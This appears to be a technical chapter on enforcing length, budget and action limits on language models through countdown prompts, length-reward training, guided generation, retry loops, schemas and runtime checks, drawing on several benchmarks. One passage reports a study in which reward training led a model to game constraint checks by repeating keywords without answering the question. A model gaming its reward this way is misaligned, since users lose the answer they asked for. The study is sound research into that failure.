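*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) combined all three arrangements. The benchmark has 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling two sets of records, in simulated companies. A task needs seven or eight input files on average. Experts wrote the criteria for each task, and a model's score is the share of criteria its answers meet.

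In the budget experiment, five models did every task with $1, $5, $10 and $50. The researchers converted each amount into tokens, assuming that 90% would be input and 10% output. With a budget of B dollars and prices of p and c dollars per million input and output tokens:

tokens = 1,000,000 × B / (0.9p + 0.1c)

Claude Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so $1 buys about 71,400 tokens of mixed input and output. The system prompt stated the budget in tokens, and the software updated the remaining amount at each step. When the tokens ran out, the model had one more turn to submit an answer. A run without an answer scored zero.

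| Model | Tokens for $1 | Gain from $1 to $5 | From $5 to $10 | From $10 to $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71,420 | +30.4 points | +6.3 | +6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74,070 | +11.2 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185,180 | +5.4 | −0.5 | +4.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | 208,330 | +3.5 | −1.8 | +1.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 645,160 | +4.1 | +0.5 | 0.0 |

With a $1 budget, Fable 5 scored 11.8% and scored zero on 38.8% of its tasks, while Muse Spark, a Meta model, scored 47.2%. With a $50 budget, Fable 5 reached 55.2% and led by less than four points. It spent an average of $32.36 per run, compared with $5.25 for Muse Spark.

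Price explains part of Fable 5's poor start, since $1 paid for nine times as many tokens with Muse Spark as with Fable 5. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same token allowance as Fable 5 and gained much less from a larger one. Fable 5's approach apparently needs more tokens. Its score at $1 is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do the same accounts with enough money.

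Benchek and colleagues also compared runs capped at five million tokens with uncapped runs of Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models scored slightly higher with the cap. The researchers suggest that a visible limit pushes a model to settle on an answer, whereas a model with no limit continues past its best attempt. That is plausible, but the capped runs had both a countdown and an external cutoff, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped.

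Spending and scores were related in opposite ways depending on the comparison. A larger budget generally raised a model's score, but within a given budget, the tasks on which a model spent more tended to score lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship reverses when one splits the data into groups. The likely reason is that hard tasks use more tokens and still go worse. Suppose a model has one easy task and one hard one:

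| Budget | Easy task | Hard task | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Spends $0.30, scores 70% | Spends $1.00, scores 20% | 45% |
| $5 | Spends $0.40, scores 72% | Spends $3.00, scores 40% | 56% |

In each row, the more expensive task has the lower score, but the larger budget raises the scores on both tasks. A developer who looked only at logs from the $5 budget might conclude that long runs are wasteful and cut the limit to $1, which would halve the score on the hard task. Running the same tasks at each budget avoids this mistake.

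## Making a limit hold

A developer whose model breaks a limit too often can change the prompt, train the model, steer it while it writes, check its drafts, or have other software enforce the limit. Each method needs a different kind of access.

| Method | When it acts | What it requires | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown prompt | While the model writes | Control of the prompt and a program to remove the markers | Nothing |
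| Training | Before the model is in use | The model's parameters, training data and powerful hardware | Nothing |
| Length-guided generation | At every token | Access to the token probabilities and a second model | Nothing |
| Checking and retrying | After each draft | A counter and extra model calls | No reply over the limit gets out, if there is a fallback |
| Enforcement | When the model produces output or acts | Control of the surrounding software | The limit holds, but the work may be unfinished |

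### Countdown prompts

Because the models they tested miscounted even short sentences, Xie and Lee wrote a prompt that never requires counting more than one word at a time. They call it CAPEL, for "countdown-aided prompting for exact length". Its rules come down to three steps:

1. Write a marker with the target number, such as `<10>`, and put one word straight after it.
2. Lower the number by one, write the next marker and add the next word. Repeat until the marker is `<1>`.
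3. After the word that follows `<1>`, write `<0>` and stop.

A ten-word reply then looks like this:

`<10>You <9>can <8>return <7>any <6>unworn <5>item <4>free <3>within <2>thirty <1>days. <0>`

A program removes the markers and leaves an ordinary sentence. The markers help with planning as well as counting. After `<4>free`, the model can read in its own text that three words remain and choose an ending that fits. A countdown in steps of five would need fewer markers, but the model would have to count the words in between without writing the numbers down.

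Xie and Lee compared this prompt with a plain request for an exact number of words. One of their tests, MT-Bench-LI, has 175 requests, including writing, mathematics and coding tasks. They ran 11 models but reported no countdown result for DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Exact length, plain request | Exact length, countdown | Average error in words, plain request | Average error in words, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
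| o4-mini | 46.9% | 80.6% | 2.8 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 74.9% | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.6% | 73.7% | 14.9 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6% | 69.1% | 19.7 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% | 63.4% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0% | 51.4% | 24.9 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 40.6% | 23.0 | 463.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.3% | 33.1% | 13.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.1% | 32.0% | 16.8 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2.3% | 30.3% | 26.9 | 51.5 |
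| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0% | no result | 45.2 | no result |

The countdown raised the share of exact replies for all ten models with a result. (GPT-4.1's score on this test is above 95% in the paper's abstract but 74.9% in its detailed results.) But the average error also rose for six of the ten, so some replies were much further off than before.

The countdown had the same mixed effect on news summaries of exactly 50 words. Qwen3-8B's share of exact summaries rose from 5.0% to 90.8%, but its average error also rose, from 6.6 words to 111. The 9.2% that failed must therefore have missed by about 1,200 words on average. Since a summary can fall at most 50 words short, some of these must have been far too long. A length check would catch them, so there is good reason to use one with a countdown.

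The method works best when the model is free to choose what to write. On open-ended texts of 1 to 1,000 words, it raised GPT-4.1's share of exact-length responses from 1.9% to 94.2%. On LIFEBench's set tasks and longer targets, the share rose from 4.5% to 39.1%. Some models also handle the format badly. o4-mini sometimes refused or stopped after the first few markers, and Xie and Lee suspect that the countdown triggers a safeguard because it looks like a request to reveal hidden reasoning.

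The markers use tokens too. If each marker takes three tokens, a 100-word reply grows from about 133 tokens to more than 400. An application that shows text as the model writes it would also have to remove the markers in real time.

The unit matters as well. When *Length Value Model* adapted the countdown to token limits, Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.8 for exact lengths, slightly below its 30.9 with a plain request. This result comes from one small model, and attaching a marker to every token is harder than attaching one to every word. All 11 models in Xie and Lee's test date from 2024 or 2025, so it is worth running a comparison on a newer model before adopting the method.

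### An instruction that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic used a related technique in its February 2025 system prompt for Claude 3.7, telling the model to think step by step when someone asked it to count words, letters or characters. Claude had to number each one and answer only after it had finished. Simon Willison noted in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) that the instruction was gone by May, when Anthropic released Claude 4. He asked Claude Sonnet 4 how many r's are in "strawberry", and it answered correctly both in the Claude app and through the API, where the system prompt doesn't apply.

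The instruction is still absent from two Anthropic prompts dated 9 November 2026, published in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) ("prompt sistem" is Indonesian for "system prompt"). It could still exist elsewhere because, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of each current prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off.

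Better training may have made the instruction unnecessary, though none of these pages gives a reason for the change. Developers who use Claude through the API never had it by default, so they would have to add their own. The instruction also applied to questions about how long a text is, and didn't tell Claude to number its words while writing to a limit.

### Training with a length reward

A developer who can change the model itself can train it to meet limits without visible markers. LARFT, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gives each reply this reward:

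reward = max(0, 1 − |length − target| / target)

For a target of 100 words, a reply of 100 words gets a reward of 1, replies of 90 and 110 words both get 0.9, and a reply of 130 words gets 0.7. Replies of 200 words or more get zero. The partial credit matters early in training, when few replies have exactly the right length and a pass-or-fail reward would usually be zero.

The training program samples four replies to each request and compares their rewards. Suppose the replies have 80, 95, 110 and 150 words, and their rewards are 0.8, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, with an average of 0.79. Training makes the first three more likely, the 95-word reply most of all, and makes the 150-word reply less likely. Because replies are compared only with each other, training can still reinforce one that is too long. If the four replies had 150, 160, 170 and 180 words, it would make the 150-word reply more likely.

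LARFT therefore also trains the model to count the words in its own replies. A reply that misses its target badly is still a perfectly good example for this task, since the program knows its length. The training objective adds the error on the counting task, multiplied by a weight, to the usual objective for the reward:

weight = 0.005 × (1 + cos(πt / T))

Here t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. The weight falls from 0.01 at the start of training to 0.005 midway and zero at the end, so training focuses on counting early and on meeting limits later.

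The 8,732 training requests were in English and Chinese. The table shows the effect on LIFEBench's length score.

| Model | Before training | Length reward only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the length reward in three of the four models, and the counting task added 6 to 12 points. Counting practice alone had almost no effect, moving Llama-3.2-3B from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. Better counting evidently helps only when training also rewards using the count, which fits the earlier evidence that a model can represent a count without its output depending on it.

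Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 20.92 points on three length benchmarks. That figure is hard to interpret because it averages gains on two scores out of 100 with a drop in average error, which is measured on a different scale. The LIFEBench gains in the table average about 27 points.

On four tests of general ability, the average loss was 1.45 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the losses on three of those tests as negligible, with none above 2.02 points. But in their results, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 82.5 to 74.5 on school mathematics problems. The length reward alone caused a similar drop, to 74.2, so the counting task did not cause it. Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly on average. Because the effect differs between models, a developer should retest the model on the work it has to do.

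This training required eight high-end graphics processors and access to the model's parameters, so most users of commercial models can't do it. The reward also works only for exact targets. For "at most 100", the program would have to give the full score to every reply within the limit and reward quality separately.

### Predicting how much remains

Another option leaves the main model as it is and adds a second, usually smaller, model that predicts how much text is still to come. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that developed LARFT, call theirs the Length Value Model. After every token, it gives a single number between −1 and 0:

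value = −(1 − γ^r)

Here r is the number of tokens remaining and γ is a constant slightly below 1. With γ at 0.997, the value is −0.03 when 10 tokens remain, −0.26 when 100 remain and −0.95 when 1,000 remain. The scale can represent very long texts but is most precise near the end, where the exact stopping point matters.

Training this model needs no human labels. The researchers had a language model write many complete replies, then used the number of tokens remaining at each position as the correct answer. In a 300-token reply, for example, 299 tokens remain after the first and 298 after the second.

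During generation, the main model proposes up to 15 candidates for the next token, and the length model estimates how much text would follow each one. Suppose the target is 100 tokens and the model has written 60, ending with "You can return the jacket".

| Candidate | Estimated tokens still to come |
|---|---|
| A full stop | 12 |
| "within" | 41 |
| "because" | 95 |

About 40 tokens remain, so the software picks "within". If the limit were a maximum, it would pick the full stop, the candidate with the shortest expected continuation, and if the limit were a minimum, it would pick "because".

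On the version of LIFEBench with limits in tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for exact lengths from 30.9 to 64.8 and its score for minimums from 89.1 to 99.5. The score for maximums fell from 98.5 to 96.1. The average deviation for exact lengths fell from 71% to 44%, which is still large. If every reply had missed by 44%, the score would have been at most about 41, so many replies must have been close to the target and some very far from it.

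Consulting the second model at every token also made generation 4.55 times slower. The researchers reduced this to 1.9 times by consulting it only at the 19.5% of steps where the main model did not already strongly favour one candidate.

The software has to see the candidate tokens and choose among them, so in practice this method is for models that developers run themselves. The predictions also depend on how a particular model tends to continue a text, and the researchers don't assume they hold for an unrelated model.

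### Counting drafts and trying again

Any developer can count a finished draft with a program and ask for another if it fails. If each draft complies with probability p and the drafts are independent, the chance that at least one of n drafts complies is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each draft has a probability p of 0.7 of complying, the chance that at least one of three independent drafts complies is 1 − 0.3³, or 0.973. A program that stops at the first compliant draft, or after three drafts, would make 1.39 calls on average.

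Real retries usually do worse than this, because a compliance rate of 70% is an average over easy and hard requests. Suppose 80% of requests are easy, with an 85% chance of compliance per draft, and the other 20% are hard, with a 10% chance, which still averages to 70%. After three drafts, 99.7% of the easy requests have a compliant reply but only 27% of the hard ones do, which comes to 85% of all requests. If 70% of requests always succeed and 30% always fail, retrying doesn't help at all.

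Giving the model a count of its output can help with the hard requests. *Length Value Model* compares three methods on Qwen2.5-7B, using exact token targets. The first samples several replies and keeps the one closest to the target. The second returns the draft to the model with the size of its length error and an instruction to add or delete that many tokens. The third, taken from *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, pauses generation between sentences to insert the number of tokens used so far.

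| Method | Length score, 2 calls | 4 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample and keep the closest | 38.4 | 47.2 | 58.1 |
| Revise with the measured error | 60.6 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| Insert the running count | 30.4 | 46.5 | 66.6 |
| Revise, with length-guided generation | 73.8 | 80.5 | 83.6 |

One draft and one revision scored higher than eight blind samples. Inserting the running count needs more calls to help, because with two calls the model gets the count only once. With eight calls, combining length-guided generation with revision gave an average deviation of 5.8%, compared with 14% for revision alone.

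Xie and Lee's tests of GPT-4.1 also suggest that a model does better when it can see its earlier attempts. A loop that discarded the conversation history reached the exact length for 32% of requests after an average of 11.6 rounds, while a loop that kept the history did so for 67% after an average of 8.2. The countdown prompt reached the exact length for 75% in one call.

The correction should include the measured number, as in "Your answer has 83 words and the limit is 75, so remove at least eight." If it says only "Too long, try again," the model has to count the draft itself to work out how much to cut.

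### The 75-word medical answers

In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) at the University of Illinois Chicago used such a loop to enforce a 75-word limit. They used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to answer patients' questions from their hospital notes, citing the sentences that supported each answer. A program checked each answer's length, citations and format, and sent failed answers back with the specific error, for up to five attempts.

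| | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that passed every check at the first attempt | 85.9% | 64.3% |
| Share of first-attempt errors that were about word count | 75.2% | 94.9% |
| Answers that passed within five attempts | 100% | 100% |

Arvan and colleagues attribute the lower first-attempt rate on the test questions to longer notes and unfamiliar types of question. They had adjusted their prompts on the development questions, which eliminated citation and format errors on the test questions but didn't carry over to length. A compliance rate measured on the data used to write a prompt is therefore likely to be too optimistic.

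The perfect final score is weaker evidence for the corrections than it looks. If each attempt had an independent 64.3% chance of success, blind resampling would be expected to pass 99.4% of the answers within five attempts, leaving about three failures among the 470 test answers. The actual result, no failures, is slightly better, but the difference is hard to distinguish from chance. The 470 answers also came from only 47 questions, which the team ran repeatedly with different settings.

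Part of the trouble may have been that the prompt for the first round of candidate answers asked for 70 to 75 words, which left no room to overshoot. Suppose a model's answer lengths vary around the target with a standard deviation of four words. If it aims for 75, nearly half of its answers will be too long, but if it aims for 67, two standard deviations below the limit, only about 2% will be. Asking for fewer words than the limit allows is easy to try, and the program can still check against 75.

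*A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries*, a blog post about the project, argues that the first-attempt rate of 64.3% is "the real number", because the remaining compliance came from the software around the model. That figure is the right one for comparing models, but the final rate and the response time matter more to a patient who reads only the final answer. The five tries in the title were the maximum. The average would have been about 1.5 if later attempts had succeeded as often as the first.

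The team later split the work into three calls: one to write an answer with no length limit, one to rewrite it in a clinician's style, and one to shorten it to 75 words. This brought the style closer to real clinicians' but made the system 9.5 times slower.

In eight cases involving sensitive medical content, the model kept declining to answer despite corrections, a failure unrelated to length. Every correction loop therefore needs a maximum number of attempts and a fallback. For a customer-service reply, the program could send a prepared message or pass the request to a person. Cutting the draft after the last complete sentence that fits also works if the order of the points doesn't matter, but it is dangerous in a medical answer that ends with a warning.

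### Token caps

A token cap is exact in tokens but a poor way to enforce a word limit. Most English words take at least one token, so a cap of 100 tokens will normally keep a reply within 100 words. But 100 tokens usually hold about 75 words, so the cap also cuts off replies longer than that. Raising the cap to 133 tokens allows a typical 100-word reply, but a reply made of short, common words can then exceed 100 words.

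The cutoff can also remove the most important part of the reply. In *Length Value Model*, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 6% of a set of school mathematics problems when a cap held its replies to an average of about 200 tokens, because solutions cut off before the last line gave no answer. Length-guided generation solved about 63% at the same average length. Stating the cap in the prompt probably helps a great deal. Qwen2.5-7B solved 81% at an average of 198 tokens when it was asked to solve each problem within a given number of tokens and cut off at that number, though some of the difference is due to its larger size.

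Caps are more useful for controlling cost and delay. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026) describes a setting from June 2026 for its advisor tool, which lets one model consult another. The setting limits how much the second model can write in each call, to prevent long responses where short ones would do. A developer who sets a cap should also make the program treat any reply that stops at the cap as a failed draft.

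### Schemas

A schema is a machine-readable description of the form an output must take. For a list of risks in a migration plan, it can require between one and five items, each with a title and a description. Some software applies the schema during generation. At each step it rules out any token that would break the schema, so after the fifth item the model can only close the list. Other software checks the finished output and rejects a list of six. Support for item limits varies between providers, so a developer should test the limit with a request that naturally has ten answers.

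Arvan and colleagues used a schema for their medical answers. In testing, none of the errors were structural, and nearly all were word-count errors, which a separate check had to catch. A schema for a list controls the number of items but not what each contains. If an answer has six points and the schema allows five items, the model can put two points in the fifth item, and the output will still pass.

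### Software that refuses an action

The strongest way to enforce a budget or decision threshold is to have the runtime, the program that carries out the model's actions, reject anything over the limit. If the refund function rejects amounts above $50, no larger refund goes out even when the model misreads or ignores the rule. The prompt should still state the limit so that the model doesn't promise a customer a refund that the software will reject.

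A money budget is harder to enforce because the cost of a model call isn't known until it ends. The program can reserve the highest possible cost in advance. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and can write up to 128,000 tokens. Suppose the next call has 50,000 input tokens and a cap of 4,000 output tokens:

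50,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 + 4,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.40 + $0.16 = $0.56

If only $0.50 remains, the program refuses the call or lowers the output cap to 2,500 tokens, which brings the maximum cost to exactly $0.50. Without a lower cap, the program would have to reserve $5.12 for the output alone. After the call, it returns the unused part of the reservation to the balance. The program has to check the balance and reserve the money in one step, or two agents could both spend the same money.

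When the program refuses a request, it should tell the model what happened and how much of the budget remains. A bare error message may lead the model to repeat the request, and retry loops were the most common mechanism in Khan's catalogue of budget overruns. The program should also reserve enough of the budget for a final answer, so that a search agent that reaches its limit can still report what it has found.

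The runtime can enforce only what it can measure. It can check each refund against a $50 limit, but it will allow two $30 refunds on the same order unless it adds them up. It can also check the model's stated confidence against a 90% threshold, but that check is only as reliable as the model's estimate.

### Matching the method to the limit

| Kind of limit | Start with | Back it up with | What can still go wrong |
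|---|---|---|---|
| At most 100 words | A target somewhat below 100 | A program count, a revision that states the error, and a fallback | The shorter draft leaves out something important |
| Exactly 100 words | A countdown prompt, or training if the developer controls the model | A program count and revision | Occasional very long replies |
| At least 100 words | A plain request with enough material to fill the length | A program count and a request for specific additions | Padding |
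| At most five items | Numbered items | A schema with a maximum | Two points in one item |
| A budget of tokens, tool calls or money | A running display of what remains | A runtime that reserves the cost and refuses the excess | Unfinished work |
| No refunds above $50 | A clear rule on which amount counts | A check inside the refund function | Several small refunds that add up to more |
| Answer only if at least 90% sure | Tests at several thresholds | A comparison in code with confidence scores checked against known answers | Poor estimates of confidence |

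## Checking what the limit costs

A model can meet a word limit in every reply while its answers get worse. If it drops a safety warning to stay within 60 words, the reply still counts as compliant, so the compliance rate doesn't reflect the omission.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They took tasks that a model had solved, turned features of its correct answers into constraints, and gave it the tasks again with those constraints added. If the correct answer had four sentences, for example, the new prompt might ask for four sentences. When eight models had to use particular keywords in mathematics problems, they met over 94% of the constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. With a single length constraint, models of up to 72 billion parameters again solved 87.5%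 of the mathematics problems, but only 73.9% of the coding tasks and 70.1% of the questions that required combining several facts.

The constraints caused only part of that loss. Qi and colleagues also gave six models longer, reworded versions of the mathematics problems without constraints, and the models failed 2% to 7% of the problems they had solved before. With five constraints, they failed 9% to 14%. For five of the six models, rewording alone produced roughly half the loss or more. When a test includes only tasks a model has already solved, any change to the prompt may cause new failures but can't fix old ones.

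Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that limits can help, but used the opposite selection, choosing 115 problems on which large models had done worse than small ones. Limits of 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension raised the accuracy of four large open models by 26 percentage points. Hakim's explanation is that large models introduce errors by writing too much. That may be right, but many other changes to the prompt might also have helped on problems where these models did badly with the ordinary prompt. To measure how much a limit harms performance, a tester needs tasks chosen without regard to how the model did on them before.

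### Four days of word limits in Claude Code

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, which helped it with hard problems but used more output tokens. Anthropic took several measures to shorten its output, including adding a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail".

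According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), the company tested the change internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating complaints about quality, its engineers then removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out on 20 April.

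Anthropic had been looking into the complaints since early March, so they are poor evidence about the word limits. It traced them partly to a lower default level of reasoning and to a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. It had fixed both by 10 April, before the limits went live.

Both limits were in the same line, so it's unclear from the account which one hurt coding quality. The 25-word limit is a plausible cause because it had no exception and applied while the work was still going on. A model can use the text between tool calls to note what it found in a file and what it plans to try, and those notes are part of its input at the next step. Anthropic doesn't give this explanation or any other. It reports that the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same limits might do less harm in a different prompt.

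The size of the drop is uncertain too. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give a margin of error or say whether 3% means percentage points. If it ran 20 evaluations, one of them could easily show a drop by chance, although that is less likely because the drop appeared in two models. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the models kept to the limits.

*Steering Behavior Through Prompts*, a chapter of a book on Claude Code's source code, describes an earlier version in which only Anthropic's own staff had the line setting the limits. According to a comment in the code, the line saved about 1.2% of output tokens compared with "be concise", and it was restricted to staff so that Anthropic could measure the effect on quality first. Anthropic had therefore foreseen a possible loss of quality and tested for it, but its first set of tests missed it.

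Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might lower quality. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company had removed over 80% of that prompt by July.

### A 3,000-word cap on planning briefs

A comparison in *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026) isolates a single limit. *MA-Bench* tests models on mission analysis, the step of US military planning in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. In each of ten scenarios, the model gets ten to twelve documents and writes a brief. Another model grades the brief against a list of requirements written by experts, 1,257 in all. A perfect brief scores 1, and certain listed mistakes subtract points.

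The standard prompt includes a 3,000-word limit and a warning that any text beyond it won't count. The software cuts off the excess before grading. The researchers also ran every model without the limit.

| Model | Limit | Average length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3,000 words | 2,333 | 0.485 |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | 7,084 | 0.562 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,000 words | 2,111 | 0.370 |
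| GPT-5.4 | None | 5,898 | 0.493 |

Removing the cap raised the average score of the 20 models by 0.098, and 18 of them did better without it. The ranking stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would mean an identical order), although Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first. Someone choosing a model could therefore use either version of the test. But a stable ranking doesn't show that the cap is harmless, because a limit can lower every model's score without changing their order.

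A higher score without the cap doesn't necessarily mean a better brief. A longer brief has more chances to meet a requirement, and the extra words lower the score only if they contain one of the listed mistakes. The correlation between a model's average length and its score was 0.70 without the cap and 0.26 with it. Without the cap, GPT-6 Astra wrote about 4,750 more words and gained 0.077 points, so the extra text added about a thirteenth as many points per word as the capped brief averaged. At 250 words a minute, a commander would need 28 minutes to read the long version and 9 to read the short one.

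Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues chose 3,000 words because real staff briefs are about that long. They had no human-written briefs for comparison, and no expert rated the models' briefs as a whole. The scores show that the capped briefs left out things experts wanted, but they don't show whether a commander would prefer the longer ones.

#### How well the models kept the cap

The researchers recorded the length of each brief before cutting it. In the main test, 289 of the 660 capped briefs, or 44%, had more than 3,000 words. Seven of the 20 models never went over. These are some of the results:

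| Model | Average words | Shortest to longest | Briefs over 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 1,482 to 2,668 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 2,146 to 2,504 | 0 of 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2,811 | 101 to 3,798 | 39 of 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3,315 | 2,703 to 4,429 | 23 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 2,846 to 7,069 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 4,326 to 6,940 | 30 of 30 |

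Most of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs went over the cap, but its average was within it, partly because a content filter stopped nine briefs early. All 90 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's briefs went over, whether its reasoning effort was low, medium or high.

The four models with the highest capped scores broke the limit in 70% to 90% of their briefs, while GPT-6 Astra, which came fifth, never broke it. The scoring may have favoured the models that overran, since they lost only the excess and still had 3,000 words graded, while GPT-6 Astra left more than a fifth of its allowance unused. Some of the points GPT-6 Astra lost under the cap may therefore be due to stopping too early rather than to the limit itself. Claude Opus 5 must have lost some of its points because the software cut off its endings.

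Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, wrote more with the cap, averaging 2,090 words compared with under 1,800 without it, and scored slightly lower without it. It seems to have treated the maximum as a target, but the paragraph that set the cap also told models to cover every section, which could have lengthened the briefs too.

### Training that puts the limit before the task

Training can make a model generally favour constraints over the task. Pyatkin and colleagues saw this when they trained Tülu 3 8B with a verifiable reward. The last row shows a remedy they tried. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

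| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and answer quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training with the constraint reward alone raised compliance but lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12 points. Scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points, so the model had learned to put the constraint first rather than simply become less capable.

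One extreme prompt combined a question about what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit with requirements for at least 972 words, four keywords, five uses of the word "interview" and six highlighted passages. The model kept repeating the keywords and "interview" in bold and never answered the question. Pyatkin and colleagues call this over-optimization, meaning that the model gets better at earning the reward in ways that no longer serve the user.

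Their remedy adds a preference model, which rates how well a reply answers the prompt. If V is the reward from the constraint checks and S is the preference model's score, the final reward is:

- V + 1 if V is above zero and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above zero and S is 7 or lower
- V if V is zero or lower

The threshold of 7 is about the preference model's average score. With one constraint worth 1 point, a reply that meets it earns 2 if it is good and 0.5 if it is poor. A reply that breaks the constraint earns nothing, however good it is. A string of keywords that meets the constraint can therefore earn more than an excellent answer that is too short.

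Adding the second reward recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval but erased over half of the gain on IFEval and three quarters of the gain on IFBench. The comparison isn't exact, because this run also sampled half as many replies per prompt. On these numbers, the second reward mostly moves the model back towards where it started. Pyatkin and colleagues recommend more work on how to combine the two rewards.

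### A procedure for finding the cost

1. Remove one limit at a time and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Two limits need four versions: both, each one alone, and neither. In the Claude Code case, this would have shown whether the 25-word limit, the 100-word limit or the combination lowered the score. The neighbouring instructions matter too, so the test should use the full prompt that users will get.

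2. Use a wide set of tasks, including hard ones where a longer answer might help, and enough of them to detect a small loss. Suppose a model succeeds on 70% of tasks and a limit lowers that to 67%. An 80% chance of detecting the drop takes about 3,800 tasks per version if each version gets different tasks. If both versions get the same tasks and the result changes on 10% of them, about 870 are enough. A test with 100 tasks would usually miss it.

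3. Compare quality at several limits as well as with none. If replies contain 95% of the required facts without a limit, 94% at 200 words, 92% at 100 and 71% at 50, then a limit of 100 words is cheap and a limit of 50 is not. MA-Bench compared only 3,000 words with no limit, so it can't show whether 4,000 would have recovered most of the loss. The quality measure shouldn't reward length for its own sake. One way to avoid that is to count required facts and separately mark irrelevant or repeated material.

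4. Measure cost over the whole task. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* describes a tool that shortened the command output its Copilot coding agent had to read. When the tool removed something the agent needed, the agent reopened the full output or ran the command again, and the average task ended up using more tokens and taking longer. A limit on the text a model writes between tool calls could backfire in a similar way if the model has to work out again what it didn't write down.

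5. Read a sample of the replies that pass, especially those just inside the limit. Repeated keywords and padding are easy to spot. It takes more care to notice a missing warning, two points squeezed into one list item, or an explanation moved into a code comment that the counter ignores. Comparing each reply with one written without the limit makes omissions easier to see.

6. Release the change to a small share of users first. GitHub cut one of its prompts by about half, and its offline tests found no problem. A trial with users then showed that agents which could have worked in parallel were now running one after another, because the shorter prompt had turned cautious advice into a fixed rule. GitHub stopped the trial and wrote a test for that behaviour before changing the prompt again.

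## Choosing between a number and a standard

Raising a word limit can fix the problems caused by the particular number, but any number will still cause some, because no single length suits every question. An instruction such as "Keep the reply brief" avoids this, but the model, and later the tester, then has to decide what counts as brief.

### What rules and standards cost

Lawmakers face a similar choice. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two options by when someone works out what the law requires. The lawmaker does this in advance when writing a rule. Under a standard, people do it when they decide how to act, and a court does it again when it judges their conduct. Rules therefore usually take more work to create than standards, but less to apply.

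The balance depends on how often people apply the law. Suppose a rule costs R to create and r per use, and a standard costs S to create and s per use. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of uses, n, is large enough:

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

If the rule takes ten hours to create and one minute to apply, and the standard takes one hour to create and ten minutes to apply, the rule takes less total time after 60 uses.

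Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. It is easier for a driver to compare a speedometer with a road sign than to guess what speed a court would later call safe.

The disadvantage of a rule is that its boundary rarely matches its purpose. A rule may be over-inclusive, forbidding things that don't defeat its purpose, or under-inclusive, allowing things that do, and many rules are both.

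| | Speed limit of 30 mph | Limit of 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Over-inclusion | Forbids 35 mph on an empty, dry road at dawn | Forbids a 130-word answer that needs the extra words for a safety warning |
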